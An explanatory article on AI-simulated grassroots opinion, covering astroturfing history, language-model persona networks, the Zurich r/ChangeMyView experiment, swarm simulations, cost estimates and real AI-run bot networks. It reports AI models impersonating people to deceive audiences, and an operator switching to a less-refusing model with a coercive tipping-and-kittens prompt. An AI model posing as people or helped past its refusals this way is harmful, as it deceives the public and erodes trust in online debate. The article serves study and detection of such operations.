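# AI-simulated grassroots opinion and its effect on the debate about AI risk

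## What is a simulated grassroots campaign, and what does AI add?

Astroturfing is the practice of making an organized or paid campaign look like the spontaneous opinion of ordinary people. The name is a pun on AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass. Lloyd Bentsen, a US senator from Texas, gave the word its political meaning in 1985. After insurance companies arranged for large numbers of cards and letters to be sent to his office, he remarked that a Texan could tell the difference between grass roots and AstroTurf. In 2018, the utility Entergy was fined $5 million because a firm working for it had sent actors to New Orleans city council meetings to pose as supporters of a planned power plant.

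An influence operation is an organized effort to shift opinion while hiding who is behind it. It can imitate an institution rather than a crowd. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an operation that imitated a think tank. Users who were very likely in Russia had ChatGPT write posts promoting the "International Burke Institute", whose website gave an address in Israel and listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. Of 36 articles OpenAI sampled from the site, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere.

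The basic unit of most online campaigns is the persona, or sockpuppet, an invented person under whose name an operator posts. For example, an office worker might use a made-up name to post about cakes and music, and occasionally about the government in Kyiv. A persona network is a set of personas that share an operator but are made to look independent. In a Chinese- and English-language operation that OpenAI shut down, one account would post a comment on TikTok or X and the operators' other accounts would reply, so that the exchange looked like a real conversation. An AI swarm is a persona network run by AI agents that remember, coordinate and adapt with little human direction. A group of researchers described this prospect in the journal *Science*.

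### Three kinds of deception

People tend to call all of this "fake" or "bots", which runs together three different things an audience can be wrong about.

False identity means that the apparent speaker does not exist, or exists but never made the statement. Hidden sponsorship means that a real person, who may believe what they say, is paid to speak and doesn't disclose who pays. Hidden coordination means that a central organizer tells people what to post and when, but readers take the posts for independent opinions. Those people may be real, unpaid and sincere. A campaign can involve any one of these without the others, so proof of one is not proof of another.

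A campaign can be organized without being simulated. In an open petition drive, for example, the organizer gives its name and asks people to sign a common text, so anyone can see that the signatures have a common origin. Advocacy groups accused of astroturfing often reply that no movement is wholly spontaneous, and they have a point. Similar behavior also doesn't prove that anyone organized it. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes that memes and hashtags can focus many people's attention on the same thing when all they share is an emotion or an identity.

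Campaigns run through volunteer advocacy apps are hard to classify as real or simulated. An organizer sends a task to supporters' phones, and the supporters carry it out from their own accounts. Act.IL, which ran until 2022, was an early example. Newer products also write the text. LogiVote generates a different comment for each user to post and has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal, while Greenfly's marketing offers to "synchronize an army of advocates to amplify your message". *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) calls the AI-written variety "cyborg propaganda". Nobody lies about who is posting, but readers wrongly assume that the posters arrived at their opinion independently.

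Such apps can let local activists, whose posts would otherwise be lost among those of advertisers and influencers, pool their attention much as a union pools bargaining power. They can also help people who write poorly express views they already hold. Kunst and colleagues accept this case for the apps on four conditions: poor groups can use the tool on similar terms to rich ones, participants can see who directs and funds the message, they can substantially rewrite it, and the operator is identifiable and subject to the same disclosure rules as other political spenders. They judge that the commercial products fail all four, but their evidence is mostly promotional material and press investigations, which don't show how often users rewrite the drafts. The disclosure conditions seem the most useful for classifying a given app, because it is close to a petition drive if readers can see who organized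 it and astroturfing with real people if they can't.

Platform rules cover this middle ground poorly. Meta's 2018 definition of "coordinated inauthentic behavior" included groups that "work together to mislead others about who they are or what they're doing". The company has since narrowed its focus to hostile actors, which generally excludes verified volunteers who post from a script.

### Two campaigns from before language models

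In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, was considering the repeal of net neutrality, a set of rules that barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites or charging companies more for faster speeds. US agencies have to take public comments into account when they make rules, and this proceeding drew more than 22 million. The New York attorney general's office later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, an Associated Press account of the findings, gives the breakdown:

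| Source of the fake comments | Number | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign funded by Broadband for America, an industry group | more than 8.5 million | for repeal |
| One 19-year-old in California | more than 7.7 million | against repeal |
| Unknown | more than 1.6 million | against repeal |

So more of the fake comments defended the rules than attacked them. The student used automated software and made-up names. The industry group paid $4.2 million, or about 50 cents a comment. According to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021), it hired six "lead generators", marketing firms that were supposed to win people's support with prizes such as gift cards. The firms instead fabricated the responses, using the names of real consumers who had not consented. One firm took its data from a breach posted online.

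The campaign's organizers hid the industry's involvement, and the contractors supplied the false identities. The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly about those identities. Three contractors agreed to pay $4.4 million. Internal documents described the campaign's purpose as giving the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. The word "cover" suggests that the sponsors wanted to make the repeal look popular and were not counting on the comments to change Pai's mind.

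The Internet Research Agency, in St. Petersburg, employed people in shifts to post online under false identities. Yevgeny Prigozhin, a Russian businessman close to the Kremlin, funded and directed it. It began targeting Russian and Ukrainian audiences in 2013 and later targeted Americans. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* draws on press interviews with former staff, leaked documents and a US indictment to describe the agency's work. In 2015 about 400 people worked 12-hour shifts there. One of them, Ludmila Savchuk, had a quota of five political posts, ten nonpolitical posts and 150 to 200 comments per shift. The targets in leaked documents from 2014 were six Facebook accounts and ten Twitter accounts per worker. Staff posing as Americans posted on US time and had lists of US holidays. Pay ranged from about $700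 to $1,000 a month, with the highest pay on the English-language desk. Managers penalized anyone they caught copying an old post.

In *The Tactics & Tropes of the Internet Research Agency*, DiResta, Shaffer and colleagues analyzed the data that the platforms gave the Senate. They counted 10.4 million tweets from 3,841 accounts, about 6 million of them original, along with about 116,000 Instagram posts and 61,500 Facebook posts. The agency had people running its more careful personas by hand, although press coverage at the time focused on bots and advertisements. It spent only about $100,000 on Facebook advertisements over two years, while the wider program it belonged to had a budget of more than $1.25 million a month. Its posts favored Donald Trump over Hillary Clinton, but most dealt with divisive subjects such as race, immigration and guns. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that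 operatives had also persuaded Americans to sign petitions and teach self-defense classes, and had obtained help from the Trump campaign with rallies while posing as US activists.

### What language models change

Identical posts expose a network of fake accounts. Before language models, people had to write each new version of a message themselves, so an operator had to choose between posting in volume and avoiding detection. A language model can reword one message thousands of ways at almost no cost.

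Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, tested how much of this work small models could do on ordinary hardware, where no AI company could watch or refuse. He wrote eight personas as short lists of traits, such as far right, aggressive and sarcastic. He then had four models respond to 180 Reddit threads in each persona, once to the original post and once to a commenter who had argued against it, for a total of 11,520 replies. In a separate run, a language model scored how well each reply's style, tone and political stance matched the persona, and the median was between 4.1 and 4.3 out of 5. None of the models refused. The choice of persona affected the results more than the choice of model.

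The personas became more extreme when they had an opponent to answer. Among the far-left and far-right ones, the share of replies that counted as strongly ideological rose from between 42 and 64 percent, depending on the model, to between 69 and 85 percent. Sarcastic and condescending personas matched their descriptions less well once the judge could see the conversation they were answering. The experiment is limited evidence about persuasion because no human read the replies, and the judge was a version of one of the four models under test. But Olejnik did show that producing such replies is cheap and no longer requires a company's permission. He suggests that defenders could use the personas' consistency to detect them, because real people are less consistent, though he did not build a detector to test this.

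AI also helps operators write fluently in foreign languages. The Russian operators in the Burke Institute case typed their requests in Russian, received English and German posts, and told ChatGPT to remove any sign of their native language. The articles on the institute's website did not come from OpenAI's models, and one of them made the kind of mistake the operators wanted to avoid in their posts. It called Germany's "traffic-light" government "the Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for a traffic light.

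Savchuk and her colleagues also had to remember the details of their characters. A program can store a persona's biography, opinions and earlier posts and give them to the model with each new request. It can also monitor other people's posts and respond within moments. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial service that worked roughly this way, running more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote the replies in the appropriate languages and decided whether each persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a given post, a decision that paid employees had made at the agency in St. Petersburg.

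### What language models do not supply

A model can write a persona's life story, but the persona still needs an account that the platform doesn't remove. Platforms can check where an account connects from, when it was created and which other accounts it acts with. In the fall of 2017 they closed every Internet Research Agency account then known to the Senate committee. Operators have ways around such checks, some of them older than language models. Software sold before then could artificially age accounts and let one worker keep up to 70 personas separate. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) finds that operators typically combine AI with traditional tools such as websites and social media accounts.

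An audience is harder to get. The Internet Research Agency built its audience slowly. DiResta and colleagues found that on most of its pages, most posts simply celebrated the group the page was for, with political messages scattered among them. One page for Black Americans, "Blacktivist", drew 11.2 million engagements. The Burke Institute's typical posts got few views, however good their English was. Advocacy apps reach their users' friends, but somebody has to recruit the users, and Kunst and colleagues identify this as the step that stays expensive. Some campaigns respond by asking users to report the political leanings of their friends and neighbors.

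### Three questions to ask of any campaign

Claims about fake opinion are easier to judge if we ask separately whether the fake opinion was produced, whether real people saw it, and whether it changed what they thought or did.

Researchers can often answer the question about production from leaked documents, account records and AI companies' logs. To judge whether real people saw the material, they look for breakout, the point at which an operation's content reaches people beyond its own accounts. They usually measure it on the six-category scale in Nimmo's *The Breakout Scale*. A Category One operation stays in one community on one platform. By Category Three, it has reached several communities on several platforms. Mainstream media coverage makes it Category Four, and amplification by celebrities or candidates makes it Category Five. Category Six is for operations that trigger a policy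 response or other concrete action, or that call for violence. OpenAI put the Burke Institute at the low end of Category Three, mainly because of Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

A low category on this scale is weak evidence that an operation is harmless. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* points out that the scale suits operations meant to go viral, and that some are not. The service Anthropic found had exchanges with tens of thousands of real accounts without one viral post, and this seems to have been deliberate.

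A high category doesn't show that a campaign changed minds either. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations?* (2026) argues that influence can only be assessed as a change in behavior compared with what would probably have happened anyway. This comparison is easy to make in a simulation. *IO Factory* (2026) runs an artificial population twice, with and without the operators, and counts only the difference. A post can contribute to that difference only if a simulated civilian has seen it. Real campaigns can't be rerun without the operators. The FCC repealed net neutrality in 2017, as the broadband industry wanted, but its chairman may well have gone ahead even with 8.5 million fewer comments.

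The Internet Research Agency's figures also need careful interpretation. Facebook estimated that the agency's content reached 126 million people on its platform, but this is only a rough measure of exposure. The agency's 187 million engagements on Instagram may include some from click farms, which sell fake likes. The platforms also withheld users' comments and records of how people came to follow the accounts, which are two of the better indicators of impact. Researchers still dispute whether the posts changed anyone's opinion.

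## Can AI systems pass for a crowd of ordinary people?

AI systems have passed for individual people in conversation, in letters to politicians and on a busy Reddit forum. A crowd is harder to imitate because its members have to look unconnected as well as human, and a political campaign may need them to keep that up for months. The evidence on crowds still comes mostly from simulations.

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, January 2026) makes the best-known case for expecting AI-run crowds that pass for ordinary people. Its 22 authors include computer scientists, psychologists, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the journalist Maria Ressa.

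### The argument about swarms

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five properties:

- They keep persistent identities and memories.
- They coordinate toward shared objectives while varying their tone and content.
- They adapt in real time to engagement, to signals from the platform and to people's replies.
- They need very little human oversight.
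- They can work across several platforms.

Most of what people call AI propaganda falls short of this. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), a study of the risks in Africa, sorts AI campaigns into four levels. At the first, people use a model to write, translate or reword messages. At the second, they direct a set of accounts with distinct identities and a common strategy. At the third, the agents change their messages or targets in response to engagement, with less supervision. At the fourth, which the study treats as speculative, the agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals. The commercial service that Anthropic found, in which Claude chose each persona's actions, seems to fall between the second and third levels.

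The *Science* article argues that agents with memory and the ability to plan could combine the scale of simple bots with the variety of human operators. One operator could then post the same opinion in many communities, worded the way each community talks, and have the AI personas like one another's posts. Readers would repeatedly see the opinion from seemingly unconnected people. The article calls this synthetic consensus, a false appearance that many independent people agree. This appearance may or may not change anyone's mind.

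The article presents the harms to democracy as depending on how platforms, advertisers and governments behave. "We're not predicting outcomes", said Jonas Kunst, its last author, in UBC Computer Science's *Swarms of coordinated AI bots can flood online communities and threaten democracy*.

### Which capabilities have evidence behind them

The article lists five advances that would make swarms effective, and the support for them is uneven.

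The claim that AI systems can mimic people has the best support. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues cite an experiment in which raters judged AI-written falsehoods more human-like than human-written ones. They also claim that swarms can escape automatic detection, but they infer this from the fact that older detectors look for accounts that behave too much alike.

The article's evidence on coordination comes from experiments in which groups of language-model agents developed shared norms among themselves. No experiment it cites has one adversary running thousands of personas on a real platform, and the article says only that this "could" happen. Its evidence on entering communities is even less direct. It includes a 2017 experiment in which simple bots helped groups of people solve a coordination puzzle, but this did not test whether a language model could win a community's trust.

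The other two advances are forecasts. One is that swarms will improve themselves by testing many versions of a message and spreading whichever does best. An earlier version of the article said that such testing "refines messages at machine speed", while the published text says only that swarms "may become increasingly self-optimizing". The earlier version also noted that a swarm can't improve without measurable feedback. Likes and replies are easy to measure, but they show attention, and campaigns are usually meant to win agreement. The other forecast is that agents will stay in a community around the clock for long periods and gradually shift its language and norms. A program can do this without tiring, but its accounts have to stay active for the whole campaign.

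In October 2026, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues still saw no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. They expect mixed operations to come first, in which models produce content in bulk and translate it, while people supply local knowledge, strategic judgment and accounts that others already trust.

They also doubt that a model can pass for a local just because it writes the language grammatically. Tests show that models perform much worse in African languages than in English, though the gap varies, and factual or cultural mistakes can reveal that a persona is fake. This gives speakers of those languages limited protection, because the shortage of data that weakens the models also weakens the tools that moderators and fact-checkers use.

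### The Zurich experiment

The closest thing to a field test was on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users. Members post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments there from accounts that posed as ordinary members.

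According to the team's own summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers filtered out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. Language models drafted 16 replies to each post, and another model chose the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher reviewed the comments for harmful content.

| Condition | What the model had to work with | Share of comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
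|---|---|---|---|
| Personalization | The post, plus the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, as another model inferred them from past posts | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Generic | The post alone | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Community aligned | The post, with a model trained on comments that had earned deltas | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human members | | 2.7% | 2–3% |

Personal information made almost no difference. The model trained to write like a successful member did worse than the models without that training, so sounding like the community and persuading it may require different skills.

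The gap between the AI comments and the human ones is large, but the comparison wasn't randomized. Each AI comment was the best of 16 drafts on a selected topic, while the human figure covers direct replies from anyone. The team also commented on 1,061 posts but analyzed only 478, because it dropped all posts whose authors later deleted them. The Decoder reports 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, a rate of 7.7 percent, which is lower than the rate for any of the three AI conditions but still well above the human one.

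*Can AI Change Your View?* reports that no member of the forum ever raised a concern that AI had written the comments. The forum's rules seem to discourage such accusations, which weakens this as evidence that the comments passed as human. When the moderators announced the experiment, they had to explain that "Rule 3" didn't stop members from discussing these particular fake accounts.

A spokesperson told Research Live, for *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, that Reddit itself had identified most of the accounts before the researchers disclosed them. The moderators' announcement listed 13 of the 34 accounts as still active, so Reddit had apparently removed the other 21. The company hasn't explained how it identified them. It may have relied on how the accounts behaved rather than on anything in their writing.

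The comments also shared patterns that were visible only across many of them. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analyzed 1,532 of the comments, from 33 accounts, in *How Far Did They Go?* About 43 percent claimed an identity, such as a profession, an ethnicity or a history of trauma. About 65 percent appealed to personal experience and about 75 percent to outside sources. The AI comments were more adversarial than human counterarguments on the same forum and relied more on authority. Half of the AI comments were between 200 and 256 words long.

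Those 1,532 comments were spread over 1,515 threads, so the accounts almost never appeared together. Because the experiment tested a few dozen impostors separately, it doesn't show whether they could support one another in the same discussion without looking organized.

### The dispute over the experiment's ethics

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the study only after it had ended. *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), the moderators' announcement to members, listed some of the invented identities: a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The moderators objected that nobody had consented and that the researchers had profiled members from their posting histories. They also said the researchers had switched from the "values based arguments" that the university's ethics commission had authorized to personalized ones without consulting the commission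 again. Jaidka and Ahmed add that the models had instructions not to prioritize ethical considerations.

The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rule against AI comments. The moderators answered that OpenAI had studied AI persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum, without unwitting participants. A downloaded copy can show whether AI arguments are persuasive, but not whether members would notice an AI among them. The need for secrecy explains why the researchers didn't tell individual members, but they could still have asked the moderators, who say they would have refused.

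The university's position changed as the criticism grew. Its ethics committee had called the plan "exceptionally challenging" and given the team non-binding advice to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. After the moderators complained, the university formally warned the principal investigator but defended publication, arguing that the risks were minimal. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, then called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. Research Live reported that the researchers apologized and decided not to publish. The short summary therefore remains the main account of their results.

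Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, was worried about the forum. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), she asked whether members would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't.

### Whether people can tell when they are looking

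The members of r/ChangeMyView had no particular reason to suspect that they were reading AI-written text. In controlled tests, people who know that some of the text comes from AI are also bad at identifying it.

Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, showed 4,600 people short self-descriptions of the kind found in job, lodging and dating profiles. The participants did little better than chance at telling which ones a model had written. They took first-person pronouns and mentions of family as signs of a human author, and a model can easily produce both.

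Conversation gives people more evidence about whether an account is AI, but it doesn't seem to help them much. In *LLMs Among Us* (2024), Radivojevic, Clark and Brenner put people and AI personas together on a private social network and told the human participants that both were present. Participants correctly identified whether another account was a person or an AI only 42 percent of the time. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen had each judge chat with a person and a model at once for five minutes and then choose the human. Judges chose GPT-4.5 73 percent of the time when its instructions gave it a persona, and about half as often when they didn't. That fits Olejnik's finding that the choice of persona mattered more than the choice of model.

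Current models are much stronger than the ones in these tests, so people would probably do no better now. But the tests were short, and participants judged accounts one at a time rather than having to work out which accounts in a group belonged together.

Politicians' offices were an easier audience even for early models. In 2020 Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University sent 32,398 emails to 7,132 US state legislators. People wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, a model far weaker than today's, wrote the rest. The reply rate for the AI-written emails was less than two percentage points lower. A reply doesn't prove that an office believed a constituent had written, since it may answer most of its mail with standard letters. Each office also received only a handful of emails, so the experiment didn't test whether staff would notice a flood of them.

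### Simulated campaigns

To study coordination without deceiving anyone, researchers have built artificial social networks in which language models play both the operators and the public.

In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) put 10 operator agents among 40 ordinary ones and told the operators to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. Half of the ordinary agents leaned toward the campaign's views and half against them. In the first version, the operators knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they met regularly to review their results and agree on a strategy. No human told the operators how to coordinate in any version. The researchers ran each version three times.

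Knowing who their teammates were helped the operators nearly as much as planning together. When they did not know, 82 percent of their re-shares went to one another's posts. That share rose to 96 percent when they knew, and was 94 percent when they also held meetings. Ordinary agents re-shared the average operator post 0.75 times when the operators did not know their teammates, 1.02 times when they did, and 1.19 times when they also held meetings. The number of comments and the diversity of the audience hardly changed.

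The same coordination made the operators look less like a crowd. On a measure of textual similarity, where higher scores mean more similar posts, the operators scored 0.89 with only a shared goal and 0.91 with group planning, while the ordinary agents scored about 0.62. The *Science* article's definition requires a swarm to coordinate while varying its content, and the operators only coordinated. Better instructions might well make their posts more varied, but this experiment doesn't show that agents with a shared goal will vary their posts without being told to.

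*IO Factory*, which simulates a population with and without operators, is much larger. In its main tests, 1,000 operators worked on 10,000 simulated civilians, and the researchers ran 13 matched pairs of runs for each of two campaigns. One campaign promoted trust in Russia and support for eating insects, and the other attacked trust in public institutions. On a scale from 0 to 10, the first shifted the civilians' views by 0.13 points on each subject, and the second shifted them by 0.34.

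How far each civilian's opinion moves after seeing a post is calculated by multiplying seven quantities, including how persuasive a model judged the post to be, how much the civilian trusts its source, how often the civilian has seen it before, and a rate that the researchers set for each subject. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on the researchers' settings, and they say that it doesn't estimate real persuasion. The campaign also had a generous ratio of one operator for every ten civilians. The results don't include any measure of whether the civilians recognized the operators as fake, which a test of passing for a crowd would need.

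A third simulation tested whether the number of apparent speakers affects opinion. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (Usman and Williamson, 2026) compared one hostile account with four that made the same argument in different words. Each trial had 12 ordinary agents, and both setups delivered exactly 60 views of hostile posts, so the four accounts had no advantage in reach. Across 448 trials, which also included two conditions without any hostile account, four accounts did not reliably move opinion more than one. The estimated advantage of four accounts was 0.06 points on a scale from −3 to +3 with the smaller models and −0.04 with the larger ones, and neither was clearly different from zero.

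This is a good reason not to attribute a campaign's reach to the number of its accounts alone. But it is a weak test of synthetic consensus, because each ordinary agent saw only one hostile post per round, alongside four from its peers, and so never saw several hostile accounts agreeing in the same feed.

All three simulations have the same weakness, which is that their public consists of language models. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) found systematic differences between how models and people respond to arguments from r/ChangeMyView. In a more direct test, *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) gave people three comments on a subject such as weight-loss drugs and asked models to play the same participants. The models struggled to reproduce how people's beliefs changed. In a pilot for *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (2026),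 agents that were free to choose their opening opinions all hedged, so they lacked the disagreements of a real public. Simulations can show that agents can organize a campaign, but they are much less informative about whether people would fall for it.

### What a thousand personas would cost

Suppose that an operator runs 1,000 personas, each of which posts 20 times a day at 50 tokens a post. A token is a fragment of text, and 50 of them make two or three sentences. The personas write

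1,000 × 20 × 50 = 1,000,000 tokens a day.

In late 2025, generating a million tokens of text cost between about $0.40, with OpenAI's smallest GPT-5 model, and $25, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. At a million tokens a day, a 30-day month would cost between about $12 and $750.

Reading costs more than writing. Before each post, the model must read the persona's biography, its earlier posts and the conversation it is joining. If that takes 2,000 tokens, the model reads 40 million tokens a day across all the personas. At late-2025 input prices of $0.05 and $5 per million tokens for the same two models, reading adds $60 a month with the small model and $6,000 with the large one, bringing the monthly totals to about $72 and $6,750.

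By the quota that Ludmila Savchuk described, the Internet Research Agency would have needed about 100 people on shift to write the same 20,000 posts a day. Even at the lowest wage reported there, $700 a month, their pay would have come to $70,000 a month. The small model would cost about a tenth of what one of those employees earned, and Olejnik found that small models could write such replies on ordinary hardware. Using the best model for every post would still be a noticeable expense. Otherwise, paying one person to supervise the system would cost far more than generating all the text.

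This covers only the text. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues point out that cheap production doesn't show what a complete campaign would cost, since the operator still needs accounts, local knowledge and an audience.

### From one convincing account to a lasting crowd

The Zurich accounts averaged about 46 comments each over four months. A persona in the cost example would post about 2,400 times in the same period, and every post would have to be consistent with the ones before it. Anyone who became suspicious could read the persona's whole history and compare it with those of the accounts that kept agreeing with the persona.

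Avoiding exposure is harder for a large network than for a single persona. Suppose each persona has a 99 percent chance of getting through a month without exposure, and the risks are independent. Among 1,000 personas, about ten will be exposed each month on average, and the chance that none will be is roughly 1 in 23,000. A campaign can continue after losing ten accounts if investigators can't trace them to the others. If they can, through shared habits or the teammates an account keeps promoting, the operator may lose the whole network. The similarity that Orlando and colleagues measured suggests that such links could be a real weakness.

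Platforms also remove accounts without publicly exposing them. If a platform removed personas at the rate Reddit apparently removed the Zurich accounts, a network of 1,000 would lose about 600 in a similar period. The replacements would have no history or followers, however well they wrote.

A fake public comment to a regulator or letter to a legislator needs to look genuine only once, and often nobody replies to it. The fake net neutrality comments were of this kind, and AI systems could now write more varied ones. Passing for a crowd is harder when the fake people have to interact over time with real people, who can ask questions, remember the answers and talk to one another.

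A direct test would place many coordinated AI accounts in a real community for months and see whether anyone noticed. That would repeat the Zurich team's experiment on a larger scale and add the deception of a false majority, so an ethics committee seems unlikely to approve it now. Better evidence will probably have to come from campaigns run without such approval.

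## What have real operations achieved with AI?

Operators have used AI to run hundreds of fake accounts at once, to sell persona services to clients, and to publish articles under the names of invented experts. In the best-documented cases, few real people responded, though some AI-generated video personas have recently drawn large audiences. Investigators can describe only the operations they caught, which may be the weaker ones.

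### Three networks of text accounts

In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) described a network on Twitter (now X) that they named fox8, after one of the websites it promoted. Linvill and Warren (2024), in *Digital Yard Signs*, examined a network that took sides in US elections. *PromptPasta* (2025), a report by Alethea, which sells tools for detecting such campaigns, covers a third network that mostly praised members of the second Trump administration.

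| | fox8 | Digital Yard Signs | PromptPasta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts found | 1,140 | at least 686 | at least 400 |
| Operator | unknown | unknown, possibly American | unknown |
| Main subject | cryptocurrency and three dubious websites | Republican candidates and causes | Trump administration officials |
| Output | about 150 tweets per account | more than 130,000 posts in about eight months | about 390 posts a day |
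| Model | ChatGPT | an OpenAI model, then Dolphin | possibly Google's Gemini |
| Response | not measured | 3,131 likes and 2,453 reposts | no overall figures |

In all three networks, accounts posted text that their operators never meant to publish. When a language model refuses a request, it usually produces a short apology, and a program that posts whatever the model writes will post the apology too. Yang and Menczer searched Twitter for the phrase "as an ai language model" and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. Most of those accounts probably belonged to people quoting ChatGPT. But some suspicious accounts kept linking to the same three websites, and a search for those links found all 1,140 accounts in the network.

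The Yard Signs accounts leaked their instructions. In June 2024 the operator switched from OpenAI to Dolphin, a model whose creator had tuned it to refuse fewer requests. The creator had also published a prompt in which he promised the model a $2,000 tip whenever it obeyed and warned that a kitten would die whenever it refused. The accounts then posted remarks about saving kittens.

Alethea found only one apparent error message, which it could reproduce word for word with Gemini. It relied more on patterns in the accounts' activity. The operator had created most of the accounts in batches on the same dates, and they posted between about 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. Eastern time and rarely on weekends.

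Tools that judge one account at a time did badly. Botometer, a program that scores how much an account resembles a bot, missed nearly all of fox8. OpenAI's detector of AI-written text separated known fox8 accounts from known human ones fairly well, but it also labeled 815 of 1,986 randomly sampled accounts as bots. Yang and Menczer checked the 250 highest scorers by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious. The connections between accounts were better evidence. Two fox8 accounts were about 12 times as likely to have exchanged a reply as two accounts in a comparison group of people who had tweeted about AI.

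### How people responded to them

The fox8 accounts had an average of 74 followers, about 14 of which were other fox8 accounts. The Yard Signs and PromptPasta accounts got around having few followers by posting only replies to other people's posts, which put them in front of those people's audiences.

The Yard Signs network received only about one like for every 42 posts, but a typical post got several dozen views. At about 40 views each, the network's posts would have had roughly five million views in total, though many of the posts were comments about sports that seem to have served as camouflage. Linvill and Warren compare the political posts to yard signs, which passers-by see without stopping. The accounts never answered replies, so they were much less interactive than the AI swarms described in *Science*.

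The network also intervened in two Republican primaries. It made more than 1,200 posts about the Ohio Senate race, where it backed Frank LaRose, and more than 2,800 about an Arizona House race, where it backed Blake Masters. Both men lost, and nobody has shown whether the posts won them any votes.

PromptPasta's operator had trouble controlling the message. After the Justice Department announced in July 2025 that it would not release a "client list" from its files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, some accounts in a cluster of about 140 defended the decision, while others attacked Trump and his attorney general. One account praised the television host Rachel Maddow in one post and condemned her in another. Alethea thinks the models were matching the tone of the posts they answered. An operator who wanted to inflame both sides might also post conflicting opinions, but giving them to the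 same persona would be odd.

In a fourth case, the US Justice Department announced in July 2024 that it had seized two web domains and searched 968 X accounts connected to a Russian network that ran on software called Meliorator. According to the department, an editor at the state broadcaster RT had organized the software's development, and an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, led the group behind the operation. The software generated personas, many of them supposedly American, and posted under their names. The department did not say in its announcement how many real people had responded.

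### The pro-Trump avatars

Video personas have done much better than text accounts. A New York Times investigation, which Malaysia's Star republished as *Hundreds of fake pro-Trump avatars emerge on social media* (2026), found at least 304 TikTok accounts that posted videos of AI-generated people praising Trump. Researchers at Purdue University found another dozen accounts across TikTok, Instagram and Facebook, and an Alethea analyst found nine on YouTube. Three of the videos used the same line, "If you support Trump, you just made a friend," spoken by a blonde in one, a brunette in another and a redhead in the third, each standing among a group of women at a sports venue.

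The accounts showed obvious signs of being fake. Captions called Trump the writer's favorite "presidont", and one avatar's hair and eyes changed six times in 37 videos. Even so, several accounts passed 35,000 followers and some posts had more than 500,000 views. Trump reposted a video from one avatar, whose accent was heavily foreign in her first two posts and American the next day. Bots may have inflated the figures, but researchers who read the comments thought that many users took the avatars for real people. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes similar accounts with AI-generated female soldiers, truckers and police officers, which thousands of commenters seemed to think were real.

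Nobody has established who made the avatars or why. TikTok reviewed the 304 accounts, reported "zero indication of covert influence operations" and concluded that spammers were chasing engagement. The personas described in the Inquirer mixed patriotism with soft-core pornography, which supports a financial motive. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit that teaches people about AI, told the Times that the operators were trying to create an illusion of consensus. Both explanations could be right, because a spammer who finds that fake Trump supporters attract viewers will make more of them, and viewers see the same apparent crowd whatever the motive.

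The Times and the researchers it consulted found no similar left-leaning network, but fake accounts don't all lean right. Most of the Iranian personas that Twitter removed before the 2022 midterms posed as American liberals.

### Services for hire

Each avatar video probably cost between $1 and $3 to make, according to Zuhair Lakhani, a founder of Doublespeed. Even $1 is nearly 90 times the cost of a text post by the most expensive model in the estimate given earlier. Doublespeed rents out AI-generated influencers for advertising and runs them from racks of smartphones. Its website offers one person the output of a 30-person, $40,000 team at a tenth of the price. Lakhani told the Times that Doublespeed had turned down Democrats, Republicans and foreign parties, but that many competitors accept such contracts. His figures partly serve to promote his own industry.

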